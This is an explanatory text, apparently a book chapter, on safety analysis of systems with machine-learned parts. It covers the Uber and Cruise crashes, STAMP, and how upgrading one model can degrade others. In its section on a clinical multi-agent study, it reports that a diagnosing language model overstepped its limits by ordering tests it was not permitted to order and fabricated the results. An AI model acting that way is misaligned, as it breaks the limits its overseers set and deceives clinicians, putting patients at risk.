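The software defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency it withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this pause, called action suppression, because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. During that second the software checked the hazard again, and the operator was supposed to take over, but she received no alert to do so. Afterwards the car would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the speed of impact.

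Removing the pause would probably not have saved Herzberg. At the permitted rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. An earlier prediction would have helped much more. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reports that, by police calculations, she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car. That takes about half a second at walking pace. By rough arithmetic from the recorded speeds, braking at half the permitted maximum from 2.5 seconds before impact would have delayed the car by that much.

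The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. According to the NTSB, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on. The system began to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

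Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was designed to handle pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber also resolved the incompatibility by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which command would take priority in which circumstances.

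### The operator and the company

Volvo's system was off and the software could not deal with a late emergency, so Uber relied on the operator. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards it, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but this is inconsistent with the tablet's data.

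Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make recording easier. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed those of the operator in the crash before it happened. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its cars had driven the route where the crash happened about 50,000 times. Operators regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it, but the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there.

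### Macrae's reading

Macrae, who studies organisational risk, analysed 48 public documents on the crash, including investigation files, Uber's safety reviews and press reports. He sorts the sources of risk into five domains, whose initials spell SOTEC, the name of his framework. Structural risks come from how the parts depend on each other, and organisational risks from weak supervision and safety management. Technological risks come from the abilities and limits of the equipment. Epistemic risks come from gaps in what an organisation knows about its own system, and cultural risks from its shared values and habits.

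Two of his patterns closely describe how uncertainty passes between components. He uses "hazard masking" for technical features that accidentally hide a hazard, such as losing an object's history when its label changes. A "failure cascade" runs quickly through functions that depend on each other. In Tempe, wrong labels led to wrong predictions, so the car took no early action, and the pause and the limits on braking then prevented late action. "Failure" is a loose word here, because the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip and the pause worked as Uber had designed it.

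The company culture Macrae describes may explain some of the design. According to press reports he cites, Uber set targets in November 2017 that allowed no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and removed emergency braking a few days later. If the reports are right, Uber had in effect lowered *C*, the weight of a missed person relative to an unnecessary slowdown. People working only on the detector could not have seen that decision in its accuracy figures.

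He describes the framework as provisional and some of the press reporting as contested. Since he derived his categories from this crash, it can't confirm them, but they do fit some other cases. In one of his examples, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care, where they had done well. The training data hid the hazard much as the lost history did in Tempe, though one good match is little evidence of how well all five domains would apply elsewhere.

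### Did the operator cause the crash?

A simpler explanation for the crash is that the operator wasn't watching the road. The NTSB gives the probable cause as her failure to monitor the driving because she was distracted by her phone. It lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The operator was there to catch the mistakes expected of an experimental system. Investigators found that she had a clear view. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the collision.

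This is good evidence that the operator's attention would probably have saved Herzberg. As with the Cali crash, though, there are several sufficient explanations, and leaving Volvo's brakes on would probably have saved Herzberg too. The operator's distraction was also foreseeable, which weakens the case for singling her out. The NTSB describes long visual distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation, and Uber had direct evidence of it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it seldom checked the videos unless someone had reported a possible infraction. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine, and in the same period it took the second person out of the cars.

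## Controllers that act on a wrong picture of the situation

In Tempe, the software predicted that Herzberg would keep to a traffic lane, the operator was looking down instead of at the road, and supervisors rarely watched the videos that would have shown them this. Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes the software, the operator and the supervisors as controllers that each had a wrong picture of what they were controlling.

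### The parts of the model

STAMP starts from safety constraints, the limits a system must stay within to avoid a hazard. The warehouse robot, for instance, must always be able to stop before it reaches a person. To explain an accident, Leveson asks which constraint the system violated and why nothing enforced it. Engineers must turn a constraint on the whole system into requirements for its parts. At the English reactor, for example, water had to flow whenever catalyst did, so the software should always have opened the water valve first.

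A control loop enforces the constraint. A controller gives commands, an actuator carries them out, the controlled process responds, and sensors report its state back to the controller. In the robot, the planner and brake controller are controllers, the brakes are an actuator, the robot's movement among the workers is the controlled process, and the camera and laser scanner are sensors. Following the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, Leveson lists four things every controller needs: a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. This process model contains the current state, the ways it can change, and the relationships that must hold. A thermostat's model may have only one or two variables, while an air traffic controller's is very large.

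Control loops also form levels. The remote operator supervises the robot's planner, managers decide how many robots each operator handles, and regulators set rules for the company. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and needs feedback on whether those constraints are being met. Higher levels usually respond more slowly; a safety standard, for example, can take years to change. People who supervise automation also need a second model that describes how the automation behaves. Leveson cites surveys in which many operators of high-tech systems did not understand how their systems worked.

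A controller with a wrong process model may take an unsafe control action. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four kinds. The robot's planner may give no command to brake, because its process model has no worker in the aisle. It may give a command that is dangerous in itself, such as steering around a pallet into a space where someone is standing. It may brake at the wrong time, when the worker is 1 metre away and the robot needs 2 metres to stop. Or it may brake for the wrong length of time, releasing the brakes while the robot is still rolling because the worker is no longer on the tracker's list.

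### How a process model goes wrong

Sometimes the controller doesn't get feedback it needs. Before the crash near Cali, the cockpit displays left out navigation points the aircraft had already passed, so the crew did not realise the one they were looking for was behind them. In other cases the feedback is wrong. Leveson describes accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which the control room showed that a valve had moved when the signal meant only that power had reached it. The controller can also misread correct feedback. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, one part of the software sent an error message, and another part treated it as data about the rocket's position in flight and gave an unsafe command.

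Late feedback has a similar effect. If the robot's video reaches the remote operator two seconds late, a worker walking at 1.2 metres per second is 2.4 metres from where the operator sees her. The operator may then approve a path that looks clear on the video but that the worker has since entered.

According to Leveson, the most common flaw in a process model is that its designers left out a possible state of the process or a possible disturbance. Better sensors do not solve this problem, because the model cannot represent the missing state or disturbance even if the sensors detect it.

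### Where a learned component can sit in the loop

The robot's person detector is a sensor, so when it misses someone, the planner gets wrong feedback. Engineers can still read the code for the rest of the loop and compare the detector's output with the laser scanner's. The main difference between the two sensors is that the detector's errors are harder to describe. A scanner's maker can state its accuracy in centimetres, but a detector's accuracy depends on what is in the picture.

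A learned component can also be part of the process model, for example by predicting where each worker will walk. Engineers can compare its predictions with what the workers do, but they can't easily check it for missing states, which are a common flaw. In a conventional tracker, they can read the list of object types and movements and notice that it has no entry for a person lying on the floor. A neural network has no such list, so the gap shows up only if someone tests that case.

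A network that turns camera images directly into steering and brake commands is the controller. Its process model is contained in its learned parameters, not written out explicitly, and the safety constraint may not be either. Dobbe says that building constraints into the training of such systems is notoriously hard, and recommends separate mechanisms that can make the system safe when the model is wrong. Software that only advises people also needs a correct process model, because it controls the process indirectly.

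Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system may be both a controller and a controlled process. The robot's planner controls the robot in one loop and is controlled by the remote operator in another. If the planner is learned, the operator has to predict its behaviour without being able to look up its rules.

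### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM).

The main source is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. In it, the law firm Quinn Emanuel examines how the company dealt with the authorities, and the engineering firm Exponent examines the technical causes, though Exponent's part is heavily redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. Koopman advises readers in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) to assume that a law firm paid by Cruise would present the facts in Cruise's favour, but he considers the basic facts accurate enough to learn from.

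These sources don't use STAMP, but they contain most of the information a STAMP analysis needs. Times in the table below are relative to the first contact between the taxi and the pedestrian. For the taxi's software, a "false belief" means only a wrong or missing entry in its process model.

| Step | Safety constraint | Control action | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impact: 7.9 to 2.9 seconds before contact | The taxi must be able to stop if someone nearby could enter its lane | It speeds up from about 5.5 to 17.6 mph | The pedestrian will stay clear, and the car beside the taxi will not hit her |
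| Lost track: 2.0 to 0.25 seconds before | The taxi must brake for a person who is entering its lane | It brakes too late | Nobody is about to enter the lane |
| Conclusion about the collision: at contact | After hitting a possible person, the taxi must stop and stay there | It selects a pull-over instead of an emergency stop | The impact was on the side |
| Pull-over: 1.83 to 8.8 seconds after | The taxi must not move with a person underneath | It drives about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph | Nobody is underneath, and the taxi is not yet in the outermost lane |
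| Remote staff: from about 5 seconds after | Someone must check the scene before the taxi moves | Nobody tells it to stay where it is | Perhaps none, but the information came too late |

#### The first impact

The taxi and a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left set off together at a green light. The pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking. Its driver fled, so nobody knows what the driver saw.

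The taxi's software was tracking both of them. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path conflicted with the taxi's own, and did not consider that the Nissan might hit her. Koopman infers that the software had no way to represent a crash between two other road users. If so, the designers left that state out. However, the prediction model was a neural network, and the redacted analysis does not show whether its designers excluded such crashes or its training data had too few of them.

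#### The lost track

The impact carried the pedestrian over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and threw her into the taxi's lane. The software recognised her only intermittently during this time. She landed 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her, when it was about 21.5 feet from the point of contact. Exponent calculates that the taxi would have just avoided her if it had sent a brake command at that moment, and that a human driver could not have reacted in time. The taxi sent the command about half a second later and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

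Exponent's summary suggests that the taxi might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but this is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, which left about two seconds in which a brake command would still have been early enough. Koopman adds that the taxi should have slowed down while she was in the crosswalk instead of relying on a prediction that she would be out of the way. He reads California law as requiring it to slow down.

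#### The conclusion about the collision

The software misjudged where she was. It had also lost her label, but this did not affect its response to the collision, because it treated anything it could not identify as a possible person. The software used an object's last tracked position to decide which side of the taxi had hit it. Just before contact, the taxi's laser scanners detected little of her except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the software recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but for this side impact the rules called for an "outermost lane stop", meant to take the taxi out of traffic.

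#### The pull-over

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, by which time its left front wheel had run over the pedestrian. About 0.05 seconds later it moved off again. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane. The taxi would probably have stayed still if it had correctly identified the side of the impact or if its map had been correct.

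Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. Her body resisted the taxi's motion, which caused a difference in wheel speeds. The software registered this as a malfunction and stopped the taxi. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Stopping was correct, but the software did it for the wrong reason and might not have stopped for a pedestrian who did not disturb the wheels.

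Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman describes what went wrong as "functional insufficiencies", a term from ISO 21448. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

#### What remote staff knew

Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona who intervened only when a car requested help. This taxi requested help but acted without waiting for a response. In Koopman's timeline, the staff connected within five seconds, with slightly delayed video and sound, when the taxi was already pulling over. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one contractor saw the pedestrian land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw the taxi pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't check these notes because one of the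 two declined an interview and the other did not reply.

If the notes are right, the remote staff had a more accurate picture of the situation than the software. But nobody could have sent a command in the 0.05 seconds before the taxi moved. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, which would have given the staff a chance to keep the taxi still.

Leveson expects trouble where two controllers act on the same process, as the software and the remote staff did here. She cites a steel industry study in which 67 percent of incidents with material damage happened in areas of shared activity, although such areas were only a small percentage of the total.

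#### The company and the regulators

Remote assistance reported a minor collision, and Cruise took two hours to raise the crash to its highest level of severity. Shortly after midnight, its press team drafted a statement that the taxi had stopped completely right after the impact. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues that the taxi had driven on with the pedestrian underneath it.

A false belief about the dragging can explain the company's decisions only until that morning. After that, the fault was in how the company used the information it had. One constraint at this level is that a company must not keep running cars that it knows may drag someone after a collision. More than 100 Cruise employees, including some senior managers, knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day, but Cruise kept its fleet on the road. Its chief executive justified this by calling the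 crash extremely rare and pointing to the overall safety record.

The regulators had to enforce the constraint that unsafe cars must not operate on public roads, and they depended partly on Cruise for information. On 3 October Cruise showed or tried to show them a full video but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably kept some of them from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, also omitted the dragging. By its own account, California's Department of Motor Vehicles at first believed that the taxi had stayed where it stopped, and learned of the dragging from another agency. Its control action, suspending Cruise's driverless permit, came on 24 October, three weeks after the crash.

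Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had meant to mislead the regulators. But Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The role of GM, Cruise's owner, is less clear. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that GM was also a client of the law firm, whose report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

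### Can STAMP explain anything?

Almost any failure can be described as inadequate control. The space shuttle Challenger exploded after hot gas leaked past a rubber seal, and Leveson describes this as the seal not adequately controlling the release of the gas. On its own, this description adds little to saying that the seal leaked, and no accident could count as evidence against the idea that accidents result from inadequate control.

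Leveson uses the redescription to raise further questions, such as why the designers chose that seal and what happened to the warnings from earlier flights. She presents STAMP as the hypothesis that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents, and a method can be useful even if no single accident could refute it. STAMP's narrower categories also exclude some explanations. In the Cruise crash, a wrong process model explains much of what the taxi did, but not the company's decision to keep its fleet running after it knew about the dragging. Leveson's claim that interaction accidents most often come from wrong process models could also be false, although testing it would require counting accidents under consistent definitions.

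STAMP gives no probabilities, so an engineer with fifty constraints can't use it to work out which one matters most. Dobbe replies that a single figure for risk can cover many different dangerous scenarios without identifying them. He wants engineers to expect an AI model to fail and to examine the safeguards around it. The Cruise crash partly supports him. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, and its staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical" even after it had happened. Any advance estimate of its probability would have been mostly guesswork. A rule against moving after hitting what might be a person would have covered the scenario without requiring an estimate.

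But under such a rule, cars that stay put after every bump would sometimes block more roads, and San Francisco's emergency services had already complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often someone is in danger when the car moves, how badly they would be hurt, and how much harm the blocked roads do. To compare these risks, engineers need at least rough probabilities from another method.

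Analysts can also draw different control structures for the same accident. One might treat the Cruise taxi as a single controller, while another separates the driving software from the people who maintain its map. A third might include city officials, because Koopman suspects that complaints about blocked lanes led to the pull-over rule. Each diagram would point to different remedies. Leveson criticises chain-of-events models because their results depend on which events the analyst selects, but the results of her own approach similarly depend on which controllers the analyst includes.

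She answers that STAMP makes it easier to keep several explanations. Her analysis of the Cali crash includes all the competing explanations, each at its own level of control, so investigators do not have to choose one. A control diagram can also make gaps easier to see. For example, drawing GM above Cruise shows how little is known about what GM did.

Leveson also reports that her group's STAMP models of several accidents were more complete than the official reports' accounts of the causes, but the group was judging its own work. A better test would be to give the same evidence to several independent teams and see whether they find the same missing constraints, even if their diagrams differ.

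## Components that have adapted to each other's errors

Replacing a learned component with a more accurate one can make the rest of the system perform worse if other parts have been adjusted for the old one's errors. Suppose the warehouse robot's detector places everyone 20 centimetres too close, and an engineer has made the planner add 20 centimetres to every distance. A new detector that measures correctly would score better on its own test, but the planner would place everyone 20 centimetres too far away.

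If a planner's hand-written code corrects for another component's errors, an engineer can find that correction and delete it. If the planner were a learned model, the correction would be spread across its parameters, and perhaps nobody would know it existed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this kind of dependence entanglement, meaning that a change to one learned component alters how well the others work. Ordinary software limits such effects with strict boundaries between modules, but these are hard to enforce when nobody can specify exactly what a component should do.

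### Self-defeating improvements

Retraining the planner on the new detector's outputs would remove the 20-centimetre error. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that retraining is not always enough. They call a model upstream if another model uses its output, and they call the model that uses it downstream. Suppose engineers replace an upstream model *u* with a new version *u′* and then retrain the downstream model *w*, which becomes *w′*. The change is a self-defeating improvement if

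loss(u′) ≤ loss(u), but loss(w′) > loss(w)

Here "loss" is the error of each model on its own test, which stays the same throughout.

To find out how this can happen, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error into parts. Let L be the expected loss of *w* when it works from *u*'s output, and let L* be the lowest loss that any system could reach on the same task. Between them lie two other values. L₁ is the lowest loss that any downstream model could reach from *u*'s output, and L₂ is the lowest that a model of the chosen type could reach from it. Then

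L − L* = (L₁ − L*) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L − L₂)

If L rises after an upgrade, at least one of the three differences must have risen.

The upstream error, L₁ − L*, comes from information the upstream output leaves out. It can rise because the upstream test rewards something the downstream task doesn't need. For example, a model that separates cats from dogs may improve by representing all dogs alike, which makes it harder for a downstream model to tell breeds apart.

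The downstream approximation error, L₂ − L₁, is due to the limits of the chosen type of model. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with an upstream model that places examples on a plane and a downstream model that divides them with a straight line. The new upstream model places the examples more accurately, but a straight line can't separate their true positions as well as it could separate the old, wrong ones.

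The downstream estimation error, L − L₂, arises because training uses a limited number of examples and may not find the best model of its type. In another illustration, the downstream model can fit curves but has only six training examples. After the upgrade, the best curve is more complicated, and six examples are too few to find it.

A downstream model with two upstream models, *u* and *v*, can also suffer from a poor match between them. Let L₁(u, v) be the lowest loss that any downstream model could reach from both outputs, and let *v*ᵤ be the best possible partner for *u*. The upstream error then has two parts:

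L₁(u, v) − L* = [L₁(u, v) − L₁(u, vᵤ)] + [L₁(u, vᵤ) − L*]

Wu and colleagues call the first bracket the upstream compatibility error. Upgrading *u* can increase this error even if *v* stays the same, because the new *u* may need a different *v*.

### A worked example

Suppose two models in the warehouse each classify an object as a person (1) or not (0). A downstream model receives only these two numbers and has to predict whether the object could enter the robot's path.

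| Object | Cases | Person? | Old *u* | New *u* | *v* | Could enter the path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in the aisle | 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worker behind a fixed railing | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pallet on the floor | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pallet on a moving trolley | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old *u* is right about 90 of the 100 objects. All 100 of its answers, including the ten mistakes, happen to match the downstream target, so the downstream model can copy them and be right every time.

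The new *u* is right about all 100 objects, but its answers are now identical to those of *v*. The downstream model receives "1, 1" for all 50 workers and "0, 0" for all 50 pallets, so it has to treat every worker alike and every pallet alike. At best, it can predict that workers could enter the path and pallets could not, which is right 90 times out of 100. Neither more training data nor a larger downstream model would help. The robot's makers would have to give the downstream model more information, for example by replacing *v* with a model that detects movement.

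Wu and colleagues describe a similar case and another in which two upstream models make opposite errors that cancel out until someone corrects one of them. They concede that such examples may seem contrived, but suggest that related training targets could produce the same pattern in practice. For example, one model might predict whether people will click on an advertisement and another whether they will buy the product, which they can't do without clicking first.

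### The stereo-vision experiment

Wu and colleagues also tested a system of a kind that a self-driving car might use, on KITTI, a public collection of driving data. The system compares pictures from two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two pictures, and a distant one in nearly the same place. An upstream model estimates this difference, called disparity, for every pixel, and a fixed formula converts it to depth:

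depth = C / disparity

The constant C depends on the cameras. If C is 400, with disparity in pixels and depth in metres, an object at 10 metres has a disparity of 40 pixels and one at 40 metres has a disparity of 10. If the disparity estimate is one pixel too low, the calculated depth is about 26 centimetres too large for the near object and about 4.4 metres too large for the distant one.

The old upstream model was trained to minimise errors in depth, which gave great weight to distant objects. The new one was trained to minimise errors in disparity, the same error that the upstream test measured. Its average disparity error was 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the old model. But the error fell only within 20 metres, from 1.32 to 1.21. Beyond that, it rose from about 1.1 to 1.2.

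Separate models then detected cars and pedestrians from the depth estimates and the pictures. Wu and colleagues tried two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, and scored them by average precision, which rises toward a maximum of 100 as a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

| Task | Detector | Old upstream model | New upstream model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
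| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| The same, after training on near pedestrians only | Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| The same, after training on near pedestrians only | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

The car detectors probably got worse because most cars were far away, where the new depth estimates were less accurate. In the decomposition's terms, the upstream error rose. The drops are only about one point and are reported without margins of error, so chance differences in training may account for some of them.

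The pedestrian results are more surprising, since the test covered only the range in which the new estimates were better. Point-RCNN lost nearly seven points. Frustum PointNet stayed level on this measure but lost about two points when scored on positions seen from above. Wu and colleagues attribute these losses to the detectors also having trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, making it harder for the detectors to learn the shape of a person. When the researchers left pedestrians beyond 20 metres out of the training data, both detectors did better with the new upstream model than with the old one.

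This is good evidence for the explanation, but the remedy is doubtful. Point-RCNN only returned to about its original score. A car travelling at 44 mph, as the Uber car was, needs about 28 metres to stop at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, even if it brakes immediately. A detector that has never trained on people beyond 20 metres might detect them too late for the car to stop.

### Correcting one part of a captioning system

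*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) examines a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists words that seem to fit the picture, a language model builds possible sentences from those words without seeing the picture, and a ranker selects the best sentence. To find out which part was most worth improving, the researchers paid people online to correct each part's output. They then fed the corrections back into the system and asked other people to rate the captions for 1,000 images.

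| Corrected part | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the detector's list of activities did not improve the captions, because the language model often could not form a sensible sentence from the correct words and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". The detector had also wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting that list made the caption worse, because the language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a sentence about a person instead.

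Nobody retrained the later parts, so these are not self-defeating improvements in Wu and colleagues' sense. The fall from 57.8 to 57.1 percent is also too small to mean much with 1,000 images. On average, most corrections helped, and correcting everything gained 29.1 points, close to the sum of the gains from the three parts, 27.5. The system's designers had wrongly expected the detector to matter most.

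### Upgrades of large language models

Many companies now build applications on large language models rented from a provider. These models generate text in response to instructions called prompts. Developers adjust the prompts and the code that processes the output until the application works with the current model. This adapts the application to that model's tendencies, including ones the prompts don't specify.

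*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured the effect of such unstated requirements across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. When a prompt did not state a requirement, an update made the model more than 20 percent worse at meeting it in 5.9 percent of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. One GPT-4o update, for example, made the model 48 percent less likely to produce skimmable text. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), prompts for a company search tool passed every test with an older GPT-4 model, but only 98 percent of tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent with GPT-4.5-preview.

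More recent models show the same pattern. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 test questions 50 times. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Even where the average score rose, performance got reliably worse on 4.4 to 8.3 percent of the questions. Asking each question only once per version would not have established any of these changes.

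Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on an instruction-following test under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A human reader might notice no decline, while a program that expects an exact format would fail more often. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models had room to change, so their percentages are probably higher than they would be for easier everyday work.

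Other evidence suggests that upgrades usually help on balance. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which used language models to judge search results, found that losses between versions declined as the models matured. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 percent of the older model's correct judgements, whereas moving back lost 21.8 percent of the newer model's. Keeping the old version therefore also means missing some correct judgements. To make its analysis possible, *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assumes that a better model in one position never harms the others. The KITTI results show that this assumption can fail, but they do not show how often.

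### From lower accuracy to a hazard

These experiments all measure accuracy or output quality, and none traces an accident to an upgrade. To tell whether a lower score points to a hazard, an engineer has to know which cases got worse and how the rest of the system responds to them.

In the worked example, the downstream model makes ten mistakes after the upgrade. The robot slows down unnecessarily for the five workers behind the railing, and it treats the five moving pallets as stationary, which is dangerous. But instead of acting on the most probable answer, the planner might slow down for anything with more than a 0.1 percent chance of entering its path. It would then slow down for every pallet, since one in ten is moving. In that case the upgrade causes 50 unnecessary slowdowns and no hazard, at least until someone raises the threshold because the robot is too slow.

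Similarly, missing a car at 60 metres may do no harm if the car detector finds it at 50, but average precision doesn't show whether the additional misses are of this kind.

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment using records of real patients with abdominal pain. One language model requested tests, another interpreted the laboratory results, and a third made the diagnosis. A system built from the best-scoring model for each task diagnosed 67.7 percent of 1,190 patients correctly, compared with 77.4 percent for the best of the other combinations. The model that requested tests sometimes stopped before it had the essential information. The diagnosing model then tried to order tests itself, which it was not allowed to do, and made up the results. This happened in 13.87 percent of cases, compared with 0.42 percent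 in the more accurate system.

The study used old records, so no patient's treatment depended on it, though a doctor who acted on an invented test result could easily harm a patient. The researchers combined existing models without retraining them, so the study did not examine upgrades. The model ranked best at requesting tests was best only by a questionable measure, the share of recommended kinds of test it covered relative to the number it ordered. Across all the systems, this measure had no significant correlation with correct diagnoses. The result may therefore be due as much to a badly chosen measure of one component as to a poor match between good components.

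### Training the parts together

If separate training causes the problem, engineers could train all the parts jointly. The training procedure would then adjust the upstream model to reduce errors in the final output as well as the upstream model's own errors. This would solve the problem in the worked example, where joint training could leave the old *u* unchanged because its answers already make the downstream model right every time.

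The drawback is that *u*'s answer would no longer mean "person". If the robot also showed that answer to its remote operator, the operator would see workers behind the railing marked as objects and moving pallets marked as people. People who work with a model also adapt to its errors, and training the models jointly does not retrain those people.

Downstream models may also need different things from the same upstream model. In the KITTI system, the car detectors needed accurate depth at long range, while the pedestrian test depended on accurate depth at short range. Joint training could find a compromise, but someone would have to decide how much a missed car counts relative to a missed pedestrian. Wu and colleagues therefore say that joint training is "not a panacea", and note that some upstream models have hundreds or thousands of others depending on them.

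Training the parts together is also technically difficult. The usual method calculates how a small change in each part's output would change the final error, which is impossible for parts such as decision trees, whose output jumps from one value to another. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports the same obstacle for systems that combine different kinds of AI component in a fixed workflow. Engineers can partly get round it by adjusting the prompts instead. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) jointly adjusted the prompts of all the language models in a system, using 100 examples. But joint adjustment improves only what its target measures. In a medical system that Lu and colleagues examined, some of the models that improved diagnostic accuracy lowered the scores for ethical behaviour.

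Components are harder to retrain together when they belong to different companies, because a customer usually cannot retrain a rented model along with its own software. The provider also decides when to change or withdraw the model. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers sometimes update a model without changing the address customers use to reach it, and they rarely publish information about whether the new version behaves compatibly.

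*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined changes to public software projects after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would retire models. An estimated 82 percent of the moves to another model came after the old one had shut down, although many of those applications may not have been in active use. In about 8 percent of the moves that Kim's coders checked, the application had hidden the failure from its users; one program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 4.5 percent of the descriptions of these changes mentioned a set of tests that might reveal new errors. Applications whose model had been specially trained to fit them needed the most work, a median of 693 added lines of code compared with 6 for those that used only prompts, because the training did not carry over to the replacement.

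Where joint training is impossible, Wu and colleagues suggest restricting what a model passes on, for example by calibrating its scores so that answers with a score of 0.6 are right 60 percent of the time. Calibration would help a downstream model that depends on the scale of the scores, although Sculley and colleagues warn that calibration layers can themselves lock in assumptions. It would not help in the worked example, because the new *u* is always right about its own question and its scores contain no information about movement. The robot's makers would discover the loss only by testing the whole system with the new model and enough moving pallets.

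## Drivers, supervisors and remote operators as parts of the system

Designers often handle an ML component's errors by adding a person, such as a driver who watches the road or a remote operator who answers a robot's queries. The person then becomes another component of the system, with inputs, delays and a process model. Even a careful, competent operator can contribute to an accident, for example if a warehouse robot's planner treats an answer as covering more than the operator intended.

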